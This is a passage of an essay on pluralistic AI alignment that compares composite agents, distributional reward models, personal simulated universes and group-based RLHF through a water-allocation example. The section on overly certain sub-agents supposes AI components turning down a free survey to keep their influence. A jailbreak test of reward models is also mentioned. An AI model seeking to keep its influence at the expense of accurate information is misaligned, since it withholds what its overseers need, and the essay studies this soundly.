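A second alternative is an agent that assumes there is one right set of values but doesn't know what it is. It gives a probability to each candidate, acts on the average and has a reason to ask questions when it is in doubt. This makes it more cautious than an agent with a fixed reward, but it can treat a real difference in values as a mistake. Suppose the agent thinks that either the public gardens or the river should get the water, and that each townsperson gives the right answer 60% of the time. If 60 people say gardens and 40 say river,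 the odds in favour of gardens are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The agent becomes almost certain that the gardens should get the water and treats the 40 as mistaken, whereas a composite agent could still give their view 40% of the weight.

A single model can also represent disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. If people disagree, this distribution stays wide however much data there is. The training data came from raters who judged chatbot answers for either helpfulness or harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm.

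| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a distribution used cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

"Cautiously" means judging an answer by a score near the bottom of its distribution. This nearly halved the preference for harmful answers, and nobody had to tell the model which raters had used which standard. The result is good evidence that an agent can take disagreement into account without a sub-agent for each side. But the distribution doesn't show whose views the low scores reflect, so the salmon's guardians couldn't use it to check whether the salmon's interests were included.

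### A universe for each person

The paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* recommends avoiding the conflict by giving each user a model that suits them. That works for the length of a chatbot's answers, but not for a river that everyone shares. Yampolskiy (2019) extends the idea to shared resources in *Personal Universes*. He divides the alignment problem into learning each person's values, combining them and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks it is probably impossible to combine them without sacrificing someone's interests, so he would skip that step. A superintelligent AI would run a separate simulated universe for each person, realistic enough to pass for the real world, and keep adjusting it to that person's wishes.

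If each person had their own universe, nobody would have to compromise, and people could undo experiences they regretted. If the AI that ran one universe failed, the damage would stay inside that universe. A composite agent can't contain failures as well, because its single arbiter acts for everyone. Two people could also share a universe, with a right to separate later, if they accepted one that suited each of them slightly less well.

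Yampolskiy names several weaknesses. Some people might want to interfere with other people's universes, another AI would still have to protect the real world and divide its resources, and living in a "fake" world might harm people even if they couldn't tell. Dividing resources brings back the original problem. If the farmer's and the townsperson's universes run on computers that the river cools, somebody has to decide how much water each gets. That decision would still require an aggregation rule, though the conflict might be milder if everyone's simulation needed few resources.

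Yampolskiy also claims that the arrangement is better for everyone except those who want others to be served worse. This overlooks people who care about what happens outside a simulation, such as a mother who wants her actual daughter to be happy, not a simulation of her. He would also let a user play a king or a malevolent character, on the assumption that the other inhabitants have no experiences. If that assumption were wrong, some universes would be full of victims who had no sub-agent to represent them and no universe of their own.

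### Visible weights

A composite agent lets people see how much weight the salmon's interests were given. If that weight is w, Irrigate scores 20 + w, Share scores 15 + 5w and Even scores 12 + 6w. The guardians can work out that the controller would have chosen Share if w had been between 1.25 and 3, and Even if it had been higher. A monolithic agent usually has no such weight to look up. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) suggests that modelling different people's values may make it easier to trace a decision to its source.

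This advantage depends on sub-agents that people can read. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) condensed each person's past judgements into a short written description of their values. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the information in those judgements that helped predict the person's other answers. So a readable sub-agent is feasible, though it loses some accuracy.

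Critics can object that the arbiter only concentrates the alignment problem in one place, because designers who can't write down the right values for a single agent may be no better at writing down the right weights for a composite. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) answers a similar worry by pointing out that a single reward signal already contains an implicit weighting, so every proposal has to deal with this problem. That is correct, but it shows only that the composite is no worse. Explicit weights also give an irrigation company a clear target for lobbying, but an official who halves the salmon's weight has to do so openly and can be asked to defend it.

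Seeing a loss doesn't make it smaller, either. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable alternatives to one target. The arbiter has to choose one plan for the river, and under equal weights the salmon would still lose, even though the guardians would have a precise record of how it happened.

### Faulty parts

Each sub-agent still has to be aligned with the being it represents. If ten sub-agents each have a 90% chance of being accurate, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are accurate is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At least one is almost certain to be accurate, and some researchers find this benefit of having many interests inside an agent reassuring. But an accurate sub-agent for the farmer doesn't help the salmon if the salmon's own sub-agent is inaccurate.

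The best reply is that an agent with a single set of values needs the same knowledge about every being, and its errors are harder to find. With a composite agent, the farmer can test his own sub-agent, and biologists can replace the salmon's sub-agent without rebuilding the farmer's, although the farmer's will need some retraining.

Whether one faulty sub-agent can damage the whole agent depends on the arbiter. Suppose scores must be between 0 and 10, and a new plan, Drain, would empty the reservoir and is worth nothing to the farmer or the townsperson. If the salmon's sub-agent malfunctions and gives Drain 10 points, Drain still loses, because Irrigate has 20 from the other two. Without a limit, the faulty sub-agent could give Drain 1,000 points, and the agent would empty the reservoir. With the limit, the faulty sub-agent could still make the plan Even win, as an exaggerating sub-agent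 can. So limits can protect the other beings from a disaster, but not from smaller losses.

The other sub-agents do much less to protect the being whose own sub-agent is faulty. If the salmon's sub-agent wrongly gives Irrigate 10 points, the farmer and the townsperson have no reason to correct it. A more capable planner makes this worse, because a search through millions of plans is likely to find one that the faulty sub-agent badly overrates. In a monolithic agent, the same weakness affects every being at once.

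### Small groups and large numbers

Learning a separate reward model for each group doesn't automatically protect minorities. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) points out that this still leaves open how one system should serve every group, and adds a maximin rule that favours the worst-served group. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested this method on film reviews, with a majority that wanted positive text and a minority that wanted concise text. The minority got worse results as its share of the data fell, because the rule relied on a poor estimate of what the minority wanted. The minority needed about 20% of the data to reach rough parity with the majority.

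Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy is to learn what the groups have in common from everyone's data, and only the differences from each group's own. Group u's reward weights are

θᵤ = Bwᵤ

where B describes a few traits that all groups share and wᵤ says how much each trait matters to group u. Across tasks in sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this raised the win rate by up to 20% compared with fully separate models.

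The same method answers much of the objection, acknowledged by Shirali and colleagues, that a reward model for every individual would take a lot of computation to train and a lot of memory to store. If a reward model needs 4,000 weights, a thousand models need 4 million. With ten shared traits, B has 40,000 weights and each person needs only ten more, for a total of 50,000. Designers could also group people. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) reports better results on a summarisation dataset when each cluster of similar raters had its own reward model. Sorensen found that clusters based on people's values predicted their answers far better than the same number of demographic groups. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates a third option, a single model that infers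 a new person's reward from a few examples.

All of these methods make the sub-agents less separate. A mistake in the shared traits affects everybody, and a cluster can hide an unusual person's values just as a pooled model does. Sharing also helps only to the extent that the beings are alike, so comparisons made by a million people may reveal very little about what a salmon needs.

### Sub-agents that are too certain

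A sub-agent that is certain of its values has no reason to seek information about them. Suppose biologists think the salmon are either hardy or fragile, with a 50% chance of each, and a free survey would show which.

| | Irrigate | Share | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and townsperson together | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Salmon, if fragile | −8 | 5 | 6 |
| Salmon, if hardy | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Without the survey, a single agent that is uncertain about the salmon chooses Share and expects 21.5 points. With the survey, it chooses Share if the salmon are fragile, for 20 points, and Irrigate if they are hardy, for 28. The average is 24, so the survey is worth 2.5 points.

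Now suppose a composite has two salmon sub-agents with half a vote each. One is certain that salmon are fragile and the other that they are hardy, and the survey will transfer all the weight to one of them. The "fragile" sub-agent expects a 50% chance that it will lose its influence and the controller will irrigate, an outcome it values at −8. Its expected score therefore falls from 5 to −1.5, a loss of 6.5, which counts as 3.25 because it has half a vote. The "hardy" sub-agent expects 8 points either way, and the farmer and the townsperson gain 2.5 between them. The total falls by 0.75, so the composite turns down a free survey.

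One remedy is to have each sub-agent predict the survey's result assuming its own view is correct. Each salmon sub-agent then expects the survey to support its view, so neither expects a loss, and the composite values the survey at 2.5 points, as the single agent does. A simpler remedy, which gives the same value, is to use one salmon sub-agent that is uncertain which view is correct. The objection is therefore strong against a parliament of fixed moral theories but weak against a composite with one uncertain sub-agent for each being. Even an uncertain sub-agent might oppose the survey, though, if its training rewarded it for keeping influence.

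### One user first, or many from the start?

Some researchers would put off building composite agents until they can align an AI with a single user. If nobody can build an AI that reliably serves one farmer, a composite will only combine several unreliable sub-agents. Yampolskiy, for instance, assumes in his proposal that somebody has already solved the problem of learning each person's values. An AI that reliably served one careful user might also help design a fair system for everyone else.

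Others think some of the hardest problems appear only when an agent has a second user. A farmer has no reason to exaggerate his needs to a machine that works only for him, but he does once he has to compete for water, so a method that worked for him alone may then fail. Whoever controls the first powerful system may also refuse to share it, which gives people who expect to be left out a reason to build their own quickly. Critch hoped a shared agent could prevent this race.

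It is reasonable to work first on learning one being's interests, because every design needs it. But some decisions are hard to reverse. Shirali and colleagues show that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are, but that a useful correction is possible when each comparison is paired with another from the same person. Developers can easily record which answers came from the same person during collection, under pseudonyms if privacy requires it, but may be unable to reconstruct this later. They should also settle who may change the weights before the system has an owner who benefits from keeping them as they are.
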